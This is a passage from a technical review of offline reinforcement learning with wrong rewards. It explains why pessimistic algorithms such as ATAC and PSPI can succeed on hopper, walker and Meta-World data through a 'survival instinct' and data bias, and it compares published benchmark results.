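where $\mathcal D$ is the dataset, $R(s,a)$ is the return that followed action $a$ in the recordings, $V(s)$ is the average return from that state, and $\beta$ controls how strongly better actions count. If every reward is zero, then $R$ and $V$ are both zero and every weight is $e^0=1$. What remains is $\mathbb E[\log\pi(a|s)]$, the objective of behaviour cloning. The policy does as well as the recordings allow a copy to do.

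With zero rewards, AWR optimises the same objective as behaviour cloning, but the measured returns match only partly. On hopper-medium, AWR with zero rewards earned 963.6, close to the 923.5 that Fu and colleagues reported for cloning. On hopper-medium-replay it earned 954.6 against their 364.4, and on hopper-medium-expert 587.3 against 3,621.2. Evidently, two programs with the same objective can earn very different returns when their networks and training schedules differ.

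A nonzero constant reward has the same effect as zero if all recordings continue equally long from a given state. If some end early, their returns differ from those of longer recordings. Suppose that, from the same state, one hopper recording ends in a fall after 10 more steps and another continues for 100, with every reward equal to 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are 9.6 and 63.4, and their average is 36.5. With $\beta=20$, the action that preceded the long run gets a weight of 3.8 and the one that preceded the fall gets 0.26. AWR therefore favors actions that avoid falling, even though every reward is the same, whereas a negative constant would make it favor actions that lead to falls.

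The audit's results support this. On all five hopper datasets, where falling ends the episode, the average reward did better than zero rewards, for example 1,192.8 to 963.6 on hopper-medium. On the half-cheetah datasets, where episodes never end early, the average reward did better on three and zero rewards on two. The average reward is therefore informative for the hopper, and treating it as an uninformative control affected which datasets were selected. Without it, the degradation rises from 0% to 26% on hopper-expert and from 0% to 90% on hopper-random, and both datasets would have passed, although AWR was weak on both.

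Cloning explains how well AWR does without a reward, but not why the true reward adds so little on medium data, where the recordings are mediocre and leave plenty of room to improve. It also doesn't explain the results for CQL, which learns values and does not turn into cloning when the rewards are zero, yet earned 5,037.2 on halfcheetah-medium with zeros and 5,546.9 with the true reward. Shin and colleagues remark that such methods also keep the policy near the recorded actions, but they don't work out what follows when the reward is misleading. With negated rewards, AWR would give the most weight to the actions that turned out worst, so by the cloning argument, the policy should be bad. A fuller explanation has to start from pessimism and from which recordings end early.

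## Why a pessimistic agent can succeed without the right reward

Behaviour cloning explains how an algorithm can do about as well as its recordings without a reward, but not how a policy trained on the negative of the true reward can outperform them, as Li and colleagues observed on the simulated hopper. Their explanation is that a pessimistic algorithm gives very low values to anything missing from the data, and a recording of a hopper stops when the hopper falls. The algorithm therefore gives a very low value to the future after a fall, whatever rewards the recorded steps carry, so the policy can learn to stay upright without being rewarded for it. Li and colleagues call the resulting incentive to remain within the data support over the long run the survival instinct.

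### Ten steps and a fall

Suppose the recordings contain two runs of a ten-step task. In one run the hopper stays up for all ten steps. In the other it falls after four, and the recording stops. The algorithm has to put some value on the six missing steps, say −2 each. Without discounting, the totals are:

| Reward for every recorded step | Run that stays up | Run that falls |
|---|---|---|
| +1, a survival bonus | 10 | 4 − 12 = −8 |
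| 0 | 0 | 0 − 12 = −12 |
| −1, the bonus negated | −10 | −4 − 12 = −16 |

Staying upright has the higher total in every row. Under the negated bonus, the six extra upright steps subtract 6 points, but the six missing steps subtract 12.

With a floor of −1 instead of −2, the last row is a tie at −10. In general, if every recorded step has reward $r$ and every missing step has value $F$, the run that stays up leads by $6(r-F)$, so it wins only if the floor is below the given reward. With $F=0$ and the negated bonus, the run that falls wins, −4 to −10. Offline RL algorithms normally assign a value of zero after the marked end of an episode, so before training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the transitions in which the robot falls. If they had kept those transitions, a fallen robot would have counted as staying within the data.

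A floor just below the lowest reward may still be too high when rewards differ between runs. Suppose a perverse reward gives +1 to each step before the fall in one run and −1 to every step of the other run. With a floor of −2, the totals are −8 and −10, so the run that falls scores higher. Preventing this would take a floor below −2.33, or below −19 if the fall came just before the tenth step. Li and colleagues prove that for episodes of $H$ steps and rewards between −1 and 1, subtracting $2H+1$ for every step outside the data is always enough. Here $H=10$, so the penalty is 21 per step.

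Their experiments used a milder floor. ATAC and PSPI could push a value down to

$$V_{\min}=\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\min(-1,\ \text{lowest given reward})$$

which for rewards between −1 and 1 amounts to −2 per step forever, or −200 in total with a discount factor of 0.99. An endless penalty outweighs a few good steps, so an early fall always looks bad. A late one might not. By the same arithmetic, a run that earned +1 for 41 steps and then fell would beat an endless run at −1. Negating a real reward probably doesn't create such contrasts often, since a hopper that is about to fall earns much the same per step as one that isn't.

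In a third run, the hopper stays up for ten steps but hops on the spot. The true reward is 1 per step for hopping forward and 0.2 for hopping on the spot. With zero rewards, both surviving runs total 0, so the algorithm has no reason to prefer either. With negated rewards, hopping forward totals −10 and hopping on the spot totals −2, so the algorithm chooses to hop on the spot. Pessimism has ruled out the fall, but the choice between the two surviving runs depends on the reward.

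### The constrained problem

To make this general, let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability of a state-action pair in the data, and define a cost $c(s,a)$ that is 1 where $\mu(s,a)=0$ and 0 elsewhere. Let $\tilde r$ be the given reward, right or wrong. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi;\tilde r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi;c)\le 0$$

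The constraint is not written into the algorithm. Because the cost is never negative, only a policy that always stays within the data support satisfies it.

The proof relies on a property called admissibility. An algorithm is $R$-admissible if, given enough data, its policy $\hat\pi$ does nearly as well as any policy the data cover, under every reward function that agrees with $\tilde r$ on the data support and takes values between $-R$ and 1 outside it. These reward functions differ only outside the data support, so a method that plans for the worst values there has planned for all of them.

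One of these reward functions is $\tilde r-\lambda c$, which subtracts a large number $\lambda$ for every step outside the data. Let $\pi^\dagger$ be the exact solution of the constrained problem. It never incurs the penalty. If $\hat\pi$ falls short of it by at most a small amount $\mathcal E$ under this reward, then

$$J(\pi^\dagger;\tilde r)-J(\hat\pi;\tilde r)+\lambda\,J(\hat\pi;c)\;\le\;\mathcal E$$

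The last term on the left cannot be negative, so $\hat\pi$ earns almost as much of the given reward as $\pi^\dagger$ does. And because the returns of two policies can differ by at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ when rewards lie between −1 and 1,

$$J(\hat\pi;c)\;\le\;\frac{\mathcal E+2/(1-\gamma)}{\lambda}$$

The left side is the discounted number of steps that the policy spends outside the data. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $\lambda=2{,}000$, this number is at most about a tenth of a step. A larger $R$ allows a larger $\lambda$, so more pessimism means less time outside the data. This argument is simplified. Li and colleagues choose $\lambda$ from a slightly relaxed form of the constrained problem, and their bound depends on how much extra return a policy could gain by breaking the constraint a little.

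The agent needs no extra data to prepare for infinitely many reward functions, because sampling error arises only at recorded pairs, where all of these functions agree. A bound proved for one of them therefore holds for the rest.

Li and colleagues show that ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms are admissible when their pessimism is set high enough. They do not show this for IQL, which Yang and colleagues used to train their policies, or for CQL, so the theorem does not cover either algorithm.

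### When staying within the data is enough

An incentive to stay within the data helps only if the policies that stay there are good ones. Write $r$ for the true reward, $\pi^*$ for the best policy under it, and $\Pi(\tilde r,\delta)$ for the policies that solve the constrained problem to within $\delta$, in both return and constraint. For a class $\tilde{\mathcal R}$ of possible given rewards, Li and colleagues call a dataset $\frac1\epsilon$-positively biased if, for every $\delta\ge0$,

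$$\max_{\tilde r\in\tilde{\mathcal R}}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi(\tilde r,\delta)}\;\big[J(\pi^*;r)-J(\pi;r)\big]\;\le\;\epsilon+O(\delta)$$

A dataset has positive data bias if every policy that maximises a reward in the class without leaving the data loses only about $\epsilon$ of the true return, even when that reward is the most misleading one in the class. The bias is infinite when $\epsilon=0$.

In the ten-step example, a dataset with only the forward run and the fall has $\epsilon=0$ if the forward run is the best possible, because it is the only way to survive. Adding the run that hops on the spot gives the opponent an alternative and raises $\epsilon$ to 8, so the extra recording makes the learner more dependent on its reward. Li and colleagues draw the same conclusion about large, diverse datasets, which can contain better behaviour than narrow ones but also more ways to survive while doing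 badly.

Expert data are the simplest source of positive bias. If the optimal policy made every recording, following it is the only way to stay within the data, so the bias is infinite for any reward. If the recordings come from a deterministic policy that falls short of the optimum by $\epsilon$, the learner also falls short by about $\epsilon$. In both cases, staying within the data leads to the same behaviour as cloning. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) similarly remarks that offline RL on purely expert demonstrations is largely unaffected by the reward and acts much like behaviour cloning.

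Data from an expert who occasionally slips can lack positive bias even when cloning works. Suppose an operator presses the button in 99 recordings and knocks it sideways in one. A cloned policy would press it nearly every time. But the sideways knock is within the data support, so a pessimistic learner with a negated reward could choose it.

Length bias arises when the longer recordings are the better ones, usually because a person or an automatic system stops the bad ones early. The policy that made the recordings can therefore be poor, as long as its bad runs end early. Li and colleagues give two rules for collecting data that would guarantee length bias. One is to stop recording whenever the immediate reward is more than a small amount below its maximum. The other is to prevent any action that would lose more than a small amount of return even if the best possible behaviour followed. An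 engineer who stops a robot arm before it hits the table is applying something like the second rule. For episodes of fixed length $H$, it is also enough that every recording that lasts all $H$ steps comes within $H\epsilon'$ of the best return, and the bias is then $1/(H\epsilon')$.

Tasks with a goal seem to have the opposite bias, because a robot that presses the button finishes early while one that hovers continues until time runs out. Li and colleagues reverse this by marking the goal as a state in which the robot remains forever, so a success counts as an endless run and a failure that stops at the time limit does not. They had to add this marking to Meta-World, where every recording originally lasts 500 steps whether it succeeds or fails. They note that such data generally have no positive bias. Whether a robot dataset has length bias can therefore depend on how the code ends an episode.

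### The main theorem

The theorem needs one more condition, on coverage. Let $d^{\pi^*}(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that the best policy spends at each state-action pair. The assumption is

$$\sup_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}<\infty$$

so everything the best policy does must occur in the data, though it may be rare. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* calls this single-policy coverage. Li and colleagues add some regularity conditions, mainly that a policy cannot gain much of the given reward by leaving the data very slightly. With episodes of fixed length this is always true.

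If the data are also $\frac1\epsilon$-positively biased and the algorithm is pessimistic enough, then with high probability, for any given reward in the class,

$$J(\pi^*;r)-J(\hat\pi;r)\;\le\;\epsilon+O(\iota)$$

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr\big(\hat\pi\text{ has left the data by step }t\big)\;\le\;\iota$$

where $\iota$ shrinks as the dataset and the degree of pessimism grow. The first inequality limits the loss in true return, although the learner may never have seen the true reward. The second does not involve the true reward at all. If the data contain only safe states, and some policy can remain among them, the learned policy will rarely visit an unsafe one.

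Li and colleagues conclude from this that offline RL is "doubly robust", a term from work on estimating a policy's value from old data. Given coverage, the learner finds a nearly optimal policy as long as either the reward is correct or the data have positive bias, so a good policy is weak evidence that its reward was correct.

The correct-reward half also tolerates small errors. If the given reward is wrong by at most $\epsilon_1$ at every recorded pair, the loss is at most about $2\epsilon_1/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step can reduce the return by 2 points, out of a maximum of 100. The same result allows a constant added to every reward. Human comparisons don't determine this constant, but that does no harm here if the pessimistic floor is low enough for the shifted rewards. It is less clear that a reward learned from comparisons meets the error condition,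 because the labels constrain sums over whole segments and the error at a single step could be large. FREEHAND's guarantee addresses this by accounting for what the comparisons cover. Li and colleagues' theorem doesn't need to, because it takes the reward as given.

### The lava grid world

A small experiment distinguishes between survival and copying as explanations for the agent's success. The agent starts in a corner of a 5-by-5 grid and can step forward or turn left or right. It earns 1 for reaching a key, loses 1 for touching lava and loses 0.01 for any other step. Each episode lasts at most 20 steps. The dataset contains 100 identical episodes in which the agent takes the best route to the key and stays there, and 400 identical episodes in which it walks into the lava and the recording stops.

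Behaviour cloning takes the most frequent action in each state, which leads it into the lava and gives a return of −1.19. Li and colleagues compared it with pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), an offline RL algorithm for small discrete problems. PEVI got 0.92, the best possible return, whether it was given the true reward or zero, random or negated rewards.

PEVI calculates values backwards from the last step. A lava episode ends in a state with no recorded next action, so PEVI gives that state a floor value set below the lowest possible return. A key episode continues to the last step and ends with a value of 0. PEVI carries these values back to the square where the two routes split. It chooses the route to the key there because the other route leads to the floor value, even though four times as many episodes go to the lava. PEVI also subtracts a penalty for rarely recorded actions, but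 Li and colleagues point out that this world has no randomness, so the penalty was unnecessary.

Every action on the way to the lava is in the data, so a learner that checks only whether its next action was recorded would detect no problem until it reached the lava. PEVI also accounts for later steps, so it avoids recorded actions that lead to unrecorded situations. If nobody had cut any episode short, cloning would still have followed the majority into the lava, but it would have had recorded actions to copy afterwards.

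The design is very favourable to PEVI because the only surviving route in the data is optimal. Cloning only the episodes that lasted all 20 steps would have worked just as well. On richer data, a value-based method has an advantage over this filtering because it can join the good beginning of one recording to the good ending of another.

### Penalties on uncertain rewards

A penalty on uncertain rewards could pull the policy towards the data, as pessimism about values does, and Li and colleagues prove that such a penalty has this effect for one kind of algorithm. MOReL is a model-based method that sorts state-action pairs into known and unknown, and sends the policy to a very-low-reward state that it cannot leave whenever it tries an unknown pair. The original version assumes a known reward. Li and colleagues analyse a variant that also learns the reward, and counts a pair as known only if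 all models that fit the data predict roughly the same reward and next state.

They prove that unrecorded pairs never count as known. If any model that fits the data has its reward changed at one unrecorded pair, to −1 if it was positive and to 1 if it was negative, the changed model fits exactly as well, since the data do not include that pair. The two models' rewards for the pair differ by at least 1, which is more than the method allows, so the pair is unknown. Disagreement about rewards alone is therefore enough to keep the policy within the data. Li and colleagues outline a similar result for MOPO, which subtracts a penalty instead.

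The variant learns from recorded numerical rewards, so extending the result to ensembles trained on human comparisons is an inference, and it calls for caution for two reasons. First, the proof considers every model that fits the data, whereas five networks with similar training may all make similar predictions about an unrecorded action. Second, an ensemble trained on comparisons should disagree least about what people compared, which may be a small part of what the robot recorded. Pessimism would then pull the agent towards the compared segments.

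In a model-free method, the penalty applies only to recorded transitions, so it can't discourage the policy from leaving the data. The penalty could still rank recorded behaviours without any information about preferences. Suppose the ensemble assigns a mean reward of 0 per step to two surviving ten-step runs. People compared segments from the first many times and from the second hardly ever, so the ensemble's standard deviations per step are 0.1 and 0.5. Subtracting one standard deviation at each step gives totals of −1 and −5, and the learner picks the run that people labelled more often. If the pairs were drawn at random, that run probably shows the more common behaviour, so the policy ends up imitating the most common behaviour in the data. Shuffling the labels before training the ensemble, while keeping the penalty, could test for this.

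A reward penalty can also cancel the survival instinct. If the ensemble's members have different arbitrary constants and the deviation is 2.5 everywhere, a ten-step run that stays up totals −25. With the floor still at −2 per missing step, a fall after four steps totals −10 − 12 = −22, so falling scores higher. The formula that Li and colleagues used for ATAC and PSPI avoids this because it sets the floor at twice the lowest given reward. The floor is then −5, and the same fall totals −10 − 30 = −40, which is worse than staying up.

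### Limits of the explanation

The theory assumes that the algorithm can find the right policy. Li and colleagues say that they ignore the difficulty of finding one that survives, and their proofs of admissibility are for finite tables of states and actions. With neural networks, hundreds of approximate updates have to propagate the low value from the point where a recording stops back to the decision that caused it, and discounting shrinks the value along the way. At a discount factor of 0.99, a floor of −200 that lies 500 steps ahead contributes only −1.3 to the present value. At 0.998, which Li and colleagues used for Meta-World, the floor is −1,000 and contributes about −370 at the same distance.

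The definition of support also fits robot data poorly, because a recording policy with Gaussian noise gives every action some positive probability. Read literally, the constraint would rule out almost nothing except states where recording stops. It would still exclude falling but permit almost any clumsy behaviour that keeps the robot upright. An algorithm trained on a finite dataset presumably treats actions that never occurred in the data as outside the support, so the theorem describes its behaviour only loosely.

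The bias in the data can also favor behavior the user does not want. Suppose recordings of the button task stop as soon as the arm presses the button, nobody marks this as reaching the goal, and recordings of hovering last the full ten steps. With zero rewards and a floor of −2, pressing the button at step four totals −12 and hovering totals 0. Rewarding the press with 1 point raises its total only to −11, so the robot learns to hover even with the correct reward. The theorem does not apply here because the data do not show what follows a press and so do not cover the best policy. Li and colleagues warn that changing the reward labels cannot easily correct such a bias, and preference learning adds only new reward labels to a fixed set of recordings.

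## Zero, random and negated rewards on thirty datasets

Li and colleagues tested their explanation by training about 16,000 agents, which took more than nine years of machine time. Half of their 30 datasets came from D4RL, with five each for the hopper, walker and half-cheetah, ranging from random movement to expert running. They recorded the other half themselves on 15 Meta-World tasks. They trained every algorithm with the true reward and with zero, random and negated rewards, the three wrong rewards that Yang and colleagues later borrowed. Each reported score is an average over ten training runs with 50 test episodes each.

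The algorithms were ATAC, PSPI, IQL, CQL and the Decision Transformer (DT), a sequence model that predicts the next action from the last 20 steps and a target return. DT is a useful comparison because it has no form of pessimism.

If pessimism and data bias explain why wrong rewards succeed, these rewards should do little harm on datasets where the longest recordings are the best or where all recordings are good, and a lot of harm on datasets that contain many ways to survive.

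### Walking and hopping

The table gives ATAC's normalised scores, next to the average score of the recordings and that of behaviour cloning (BC).

| Dataset | Recordings | BC | True | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| hopper-medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
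| hopper-medium-expert | 64.8 | 53.6 | 104.2 | 106.4 | 92.2 | 90.4 |
| walker2d-medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 82.7 | 103.0 | 105.9 | 96.8 | 93.6 | 72.7 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
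| halfcheetah-expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On hopper-medium, ATAC scored higher with each of the wrong rewards than with the true one because the hopper stayed up longer. The recorded hopper stayed up for 457 steps on average, and the policy trained on negated rewards stayed up for 998 of a possible 1,000. That policy hopped slightly more slowly than the recorded hopper, scoring 9.2 points per 100 steps compared with 9.7. The policy trained on the true reward hopped faster, at 10.5 points per 100 steps, but stayed up for only 808 steps.

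This fits the theory well. In hopper-medium, a recording's score is almost proportional to its length, so a robot that stays up the way the recorded one did also moves forward. PSPI, the other algorithm in the experiment proven to be pessimistic, scored 94.5 with the true reward and between 88.4 and 92.7 with the wrong ones. The wrong rewards led to scores close to the true reward's with both algorithms, but to higher scores only with ATAC.

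The medium-replay data include many more ways to stay upright. ATAC still kept the hopper up for over 900 steps with every wrong reward, but it moved more slowly with zero and negated rewards, earning 7.3 and 5.3 points per 100 steps, compared with 10.2 with the true reward.

The lowest scores probably belong to robots that hardly move. The hopper's true reward is 1 for each upright step, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort, so a hopper that stands still for a whole episode earns about 1,000 points. D4RL's reference expert earns 3,234, which gives standing still a normalised score of about 31. With negated rewards on medium-replay, PSPI scored 31.0 and stayed upright for all 1,000 steps in every run. The negated reward penalises both upright steps and forward speed, and the agent can avoid only the speed penalty without falling.

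On hopper-random, ATAC scored 30.5 with the negated reward, more than five times its score with the true reward. Standing still explains this result too, because a motionless hopper scores about the same.

If the reward determines which way of surviving a policy learns, training on the medium-expert data with a negated reward should produce the medium behaviour, not the expert behaviour. With the negated reward, adding the expert recordings to the medium data changed ATAC's score from 91.5 to 90.4 on the hopper and from 41.4 to 41.0 on the half-cheetah, and left it at 72.7 on the walker. With the true reward, adding them raised all three scores by about 20 points or more.

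Half-cheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so these data have no length bias. On halfcheetah-medium, no algorithm scored above 43.5 with a wrong reward, and BC scored 42.2. The true reward raised CQL to 57.2 and ATAC to 51.2. With wrong rewards, the algorithms at best imitated the recordings well, as the theory predicts. On the expert data, good imitation is enough, and ATAC lost less than two points with any wrong reward. On halfcheetah-random, ATAC scored 2.2 with all four rewards, but like AWR in Shin and colleagues' audit, it learned too poorly there to show an effect of the reward. On the same data, CQL scored 30.7 with the true reward and 1.0 with zero rewards.

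A wrong-reward score above that of BC doesn't prove that a survival instinct was at work. On hopper-medium-replay, DT scored 60.7 with zero rewards, against 26.7 for BC, even though DT has no pessimism and the target return gives it no information when every return is zero. DT's memory of the last 20 steps may account for the difference.

### The deleted falls

For the hopper and the walker, only the wrong-reward runs left out the falls, so their data also differed from that of the true-reward runs. Li and colleagues had to delete the whole rows for these falls, instead of just the end-of-episode marks, because D4RL stores a placeholder there in place of the next state.

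To separate the effect of deleting the falls from that of changing the reward, they also trained agents with the true reward on the data without the falls. They report similar results with and without the deletion for ATAC and PSPI, which is right for most of the datasets. On hopper-random, however, the deletion alone raised ATAC's score from 5.6 to 18.8 and PSPI's from 7.2 to 17.1. On hopper-medium it raised ATAC's score from 84.8 to 88.1, about a third of the lead that zero rewards had over the true reward.

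The deletion had a much larger effect on IQL and CQL:

| Algorithm and dataset | True | True, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, hopper-medium-replay | 61.0 | 6.1 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| IQL, hopper-expert | 110.3 | 24.3 | 66.7 | 73.5 | 48.5 |
| IQL, walker2d-medium | 78.4 | 39.3 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 53.3 |
| IQL, walker2d-medium-expert | 111.0 | 28.0 | 106.2 | 71.5 | 70.7 |
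| CQL, hopper-expert | 101.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 66.0 |
| CQL, walker2d-medium | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| CQL, walker2d-medium-expert | 109.3 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 28.0 |

With the correct reward, CQL scored only 2.1 on walker2d-medium once the falls were removed, so its drop from 81.4 to 2.0 is not strong evidence that it needs a correct reward. IQL's collapse on hopper-medium-replay is not strong evidence either, for the same reason. On the other three IQL datasets in the table, every wrong reward did better than the true reward on the same rows.

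Li and colleagues suggest that training becomes less stable without end-of-episode signals. A recorded fall fixes the value of what follows at zero, and the algorithm works backwards from there. When the row recording the fall is removed, the row before it leads to a state from which the data contain no action, so its target depends on the network's prediction for that state. True rewards on the hopper and the walker are mostly positive, so an error in that prediction can compound. With zero rewards, less pushes the values away from zero, and IQL then behaves much like BC. On hopper-medium, for example, IQL scored 53.1 with zero rewards and BC scored 53.3.

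The hopper and walker results are therefore good evidence about ATAC and PSPI but poor evidence about how IQL and CQL respond to wrong rewards. The half-cheetah results are better evidence about IQL and CQL, because half-cheetah episodes never end early and there was nothing to delete. CQL's scores need some caution in any case, because its true-reward score on hopper-medium dropped from 85.0 to 48.0 when Li and colleagues gave it the larger network and the policy distribution that they used for ATAC.

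### Settings chosen with the true reward

Every algorithm except DT has settings that control how pessimistic it is. Li and colleagues tried four combinations of these settings for each dataset and each reward, with two training runs per combination on D4RL and three on Meta-World. They kept the combination that scored best on the true reward, then trained ten new agents with it.

The agents with wrong rewards thus received a little information about the true reward. A choice among four options carries at most two bits, which is too little to teach a robot to hop. But it can determine whether the algorithm relies on the given reward or mostly stays close to the data, which matters a great deal when the reward is misleading.

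The chosen settings suggest that ATAC was often tuned to be more pessimistic with negated rewards than with true ones. ATAC has a weight for how closely its value function must fit the data, and a lower weight makes it more pessimistic. The lowest of the four weights performed best on 11 of the 15 D4RL datasets with negated rewards, compared with four with true rewards. On hopper-medium-replay, the best weight was 100 for the true reward and 0.1 for its negation.

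Choosing the level of pessimism this way requires the true reward, so someone who has only a learned reward couldn't do it. The wrong-reward scores show what an algorithm can achieve when its level of pessimism is well chosen. A fixed level would probably do worse on some datasets, but it is unclear how much worse because the published results cover only the best-scoring settings.

Two training runs were also sometimes too few for reliable tuning. For example, PSPI with random rewards on hopper-medium-expert averaged 101.1 during tuning but 58.8 in the ten final runs.

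### Robot-arm tasks with a different ending

On the Meta-World tasks, Li and colleagues ended each episode at success and marked the goal as final, so that a success counts as an endless run. They also rescaled the rewards from [0, 10] to [−1, 0]. Negated rewards then lie between 0 and 1, as the random ones do, so a failed episode that lasts the full 500 steps can have a far higher total under either than a quick success.

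With negated rewards, a learner can still prefer to succeed because the pessimistic floor of ATAC and PSPI can outweigh the rewards of a failed run. Suppose that every step of a failed run earns 1, the largest possible negated reward. With the discount factor of 0.998 for these tasks, 500 such steps are worth 316, and the floor contributes −367. The failed run totals −51, while a successful run can't total less than 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the failed run would total about 98, and failing would look better than an early success. The result depends on the discount factor as well as on the mark at the goal. It also requires the value function to propagate the low value back across hundreds of steps.

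ATAC and PSPI apparently did this on many tasks. BC, which uses no reward, had an average success rate of 71% over all 15 tasks.

| Algorithm | True | Zero | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 73 | 72 | 71 |
| PSPI | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| IQL | 69 | 70 | 56 |
| CQL | 48 | 43 | 42 |
| DT | 59 | 59 | 60 |

The correct reward improved ATAC and PSPI by two or three percentage points and did not improve DT. Only IQL did much worse with negated rewards. For example, its success rate at inserting a peg fell from 60% to 11%, while ATAC's rose from 82% to 92%.

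The averages don't show how much success rates changed on individual datasets, in both directions. On hand-insert, ATAC succeeded in 80% of attempts with the true reward and 36% with zero rewards. On box-close, it succeeded in 20% with the true reward, 50% with zero rewards and 53% with negated rewards. All three were below BC's 57%. Li and colleagues suggest that ATAC and PSPI sometimes do worse than BC, even with the true reward, because of overfitting or optimisation errors. A high score with a wrong reward is therefore open to two explanations: the data may be so favourable that the reward hardly matters, or the algorithm may be making poor use of a reward that could have helped.

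BC did well because all the recordings came from a competent scripted controller, most of them with added noise. The results also depend on the altered ending, where success ends an episode, and don't carry over to the original equal-length Meta-World data, which generally lack a positive bias.

### Learning from safe recordings

The theory also predicts that an agent trained only on safe states will mostly remain in safe states. Li and colleagues tested this prediction on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, a simulated benchmark in which robots incur a cost for unsafe behaviour. They deleted every transition that had a cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest.

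ATAC kept the total cost within the benchmark's limit on nine datasets and PSPI on six. The best specialised safety method for each dataset did so on seven, with access to the unsafe recordings and the limit. But ATAC and PSPI had costs between 2.4 and 6 times the limit on the four "circle" tasks. Li and colleagues suspect that these data are hard for every method, although a specialised one stayed well within the limit on one of the four. They call the results preliminary. The agents trained with the true rewards, so the experiment doesn't test whether they would remain safe with wrong ones.

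### Datasets on which wrong rewards fail

In 2024, Choi and colleagues repeated the three wrong-reward controls on new datasets they had built for testing preference learning, and the results look very different. They wanted to make sure that an agent couldn't do well on these datasets without a good reward. They used IQL with the same settings throughout, so the choice of settings didn't help the wrong-reward agents.

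On the eight Meta-World datasets made from training histories, IQL succeeded in an average of 86% of attempts with the true reward, 10% with zero rewards, 9% with random ones and 0.3% with negated ones. On the three mixed datasets, which include some expert runs, it succeeded in 65% to 85% of attempts with the true reward and no more than 5% with any of the wrong ones.

Two tasks appear in both studies, so it is possible to compare IQL's success rates directly:

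| Task | Study | True | Zero | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box-close | Li and colleagues | 58% | 54% | 23% |
| Box-close | Choi and colleagues | 93% | 1% | 0% |
| Drawer-open | Li and colleagues | 93% | 84% | 52% |
| Drawer-open | Choi and colleagues | 100% | 26% | 0% |

Tuning can hardly explain the gap in the zero-reward column. With zero rewards, IQL should be equivalent to BC whatever its settings, so the main cause must be the recordings. A training history contains all the failures from before the arm learned the task. On lever-pull, for example, the arm succeeded 78% of the time when recording stopped, but IQL with zero rewards succeeded only 1.3% of the time. Tuning could matter more for negated rewards, but the comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of the data.

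These results agree with the theory, which guarantees success with wrong rewards only if the data are positively biased. Choi and colleagues ran the controls to confirm that their datasets were suitable, so the results show that unbiased robot data can be collected, but not how common they are. The zero-reward scores of Yang and colleagues fall in between.

Choi and colleagues also tested three walking and hopping tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks in which a fall doesn't end the episode. On the walking task, the return fell from 840 with the true reward to 190 with zero rewards and 29 with negated rewards. This drop would be expected if early endings had protected the D4RL walker. But IQL also did badly with wrong rewards on D4RL's walker2d-medium-replay, where falls do end episodes, so a run with ATAC or PSPI would be needed to tell whether the endings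 made the difference.

The more recent *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, from September 2026, reports two reference scores for each of its offline tasks, one from IQL with the true reward and one from IQL with zero reward. On most of the tasks, policies trained on learned rewards scored between the two. Like the study by Choi and colleagues, this one relies on IQL, and nobody has proved that IQL has the kind of pessimism the theory requires. Both studies are therefore better evidence about the data than about the algorithms for which Li and colleagues found the strongest effect.

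Li and colleagues did not test camera images or model-based methods, and they name both as open questions. Their proofs for MOReL and MOPO may not carry over to neural dynamics models, which can fail to detect when a simulation has moved outside the recorded data. Images also make it harder to say which states are within the data, because two pictures of the same situation almost never match exactly.

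## Evidence from physical robots

None of the physical-robot studies described below repeated Li and colleagues' experiment by training a policy on random or negated rewards and then running it on a robot. The studies also didn't lower a learned reward where an ensemble of reward models disagreed, though such experiments may exist elsewhere. Most of them compare policies trained with a reward to policies that only copy recordings, and some also test reward models directly.

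*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models* (2020) comes closest to testing a penalised learned reward on a physical robot. A Franka arm had to close a drawer using images from one overhead camera, and the reward was a classifier's output probability. The paper compares its model-based algorithm, LOMPO, with two other methods that had a success rate of 0% on the robot, and attributes the difference to LOMPO's "uncertainty estimation and pessimism". The comparison doesn't separate uncertainty about the classifier from uncertainty about the simulated movements, so it supports pessimism in general rather than pessimism about the reward.

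### Sketched rewards and stored recordings

Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, taught a Sawyer arm to lift a block, stack one block on another and lift a cloth. They had stored over 400 hours of robot experience, much of it from other tasks, and used about 190 hours for the block tasks and another 190 or so for the cloth. To define a task, a person watched a recording and drew a curve between 0 and 1 showing the robot's progress. People drew these curves for 894 episodes of lifting, 1,201 of stacking and 585 of the cloth task, about 2 to 3% of the recordings for each task.

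Annotators agreed on which moments of an episode were better but not on the scale, so the reward model learned mainly from comparisons. If an annotator's sketch scored one frame more than 0.2 above another from the same episode, the loss pushed their predicted rewards at least 0.1 apart. A second term pushed the rewards of successful frames above 0.9 and those of all other frames below 0.7. This term also fixed the additive constant in the rewards, which comparisons alone do not determine.

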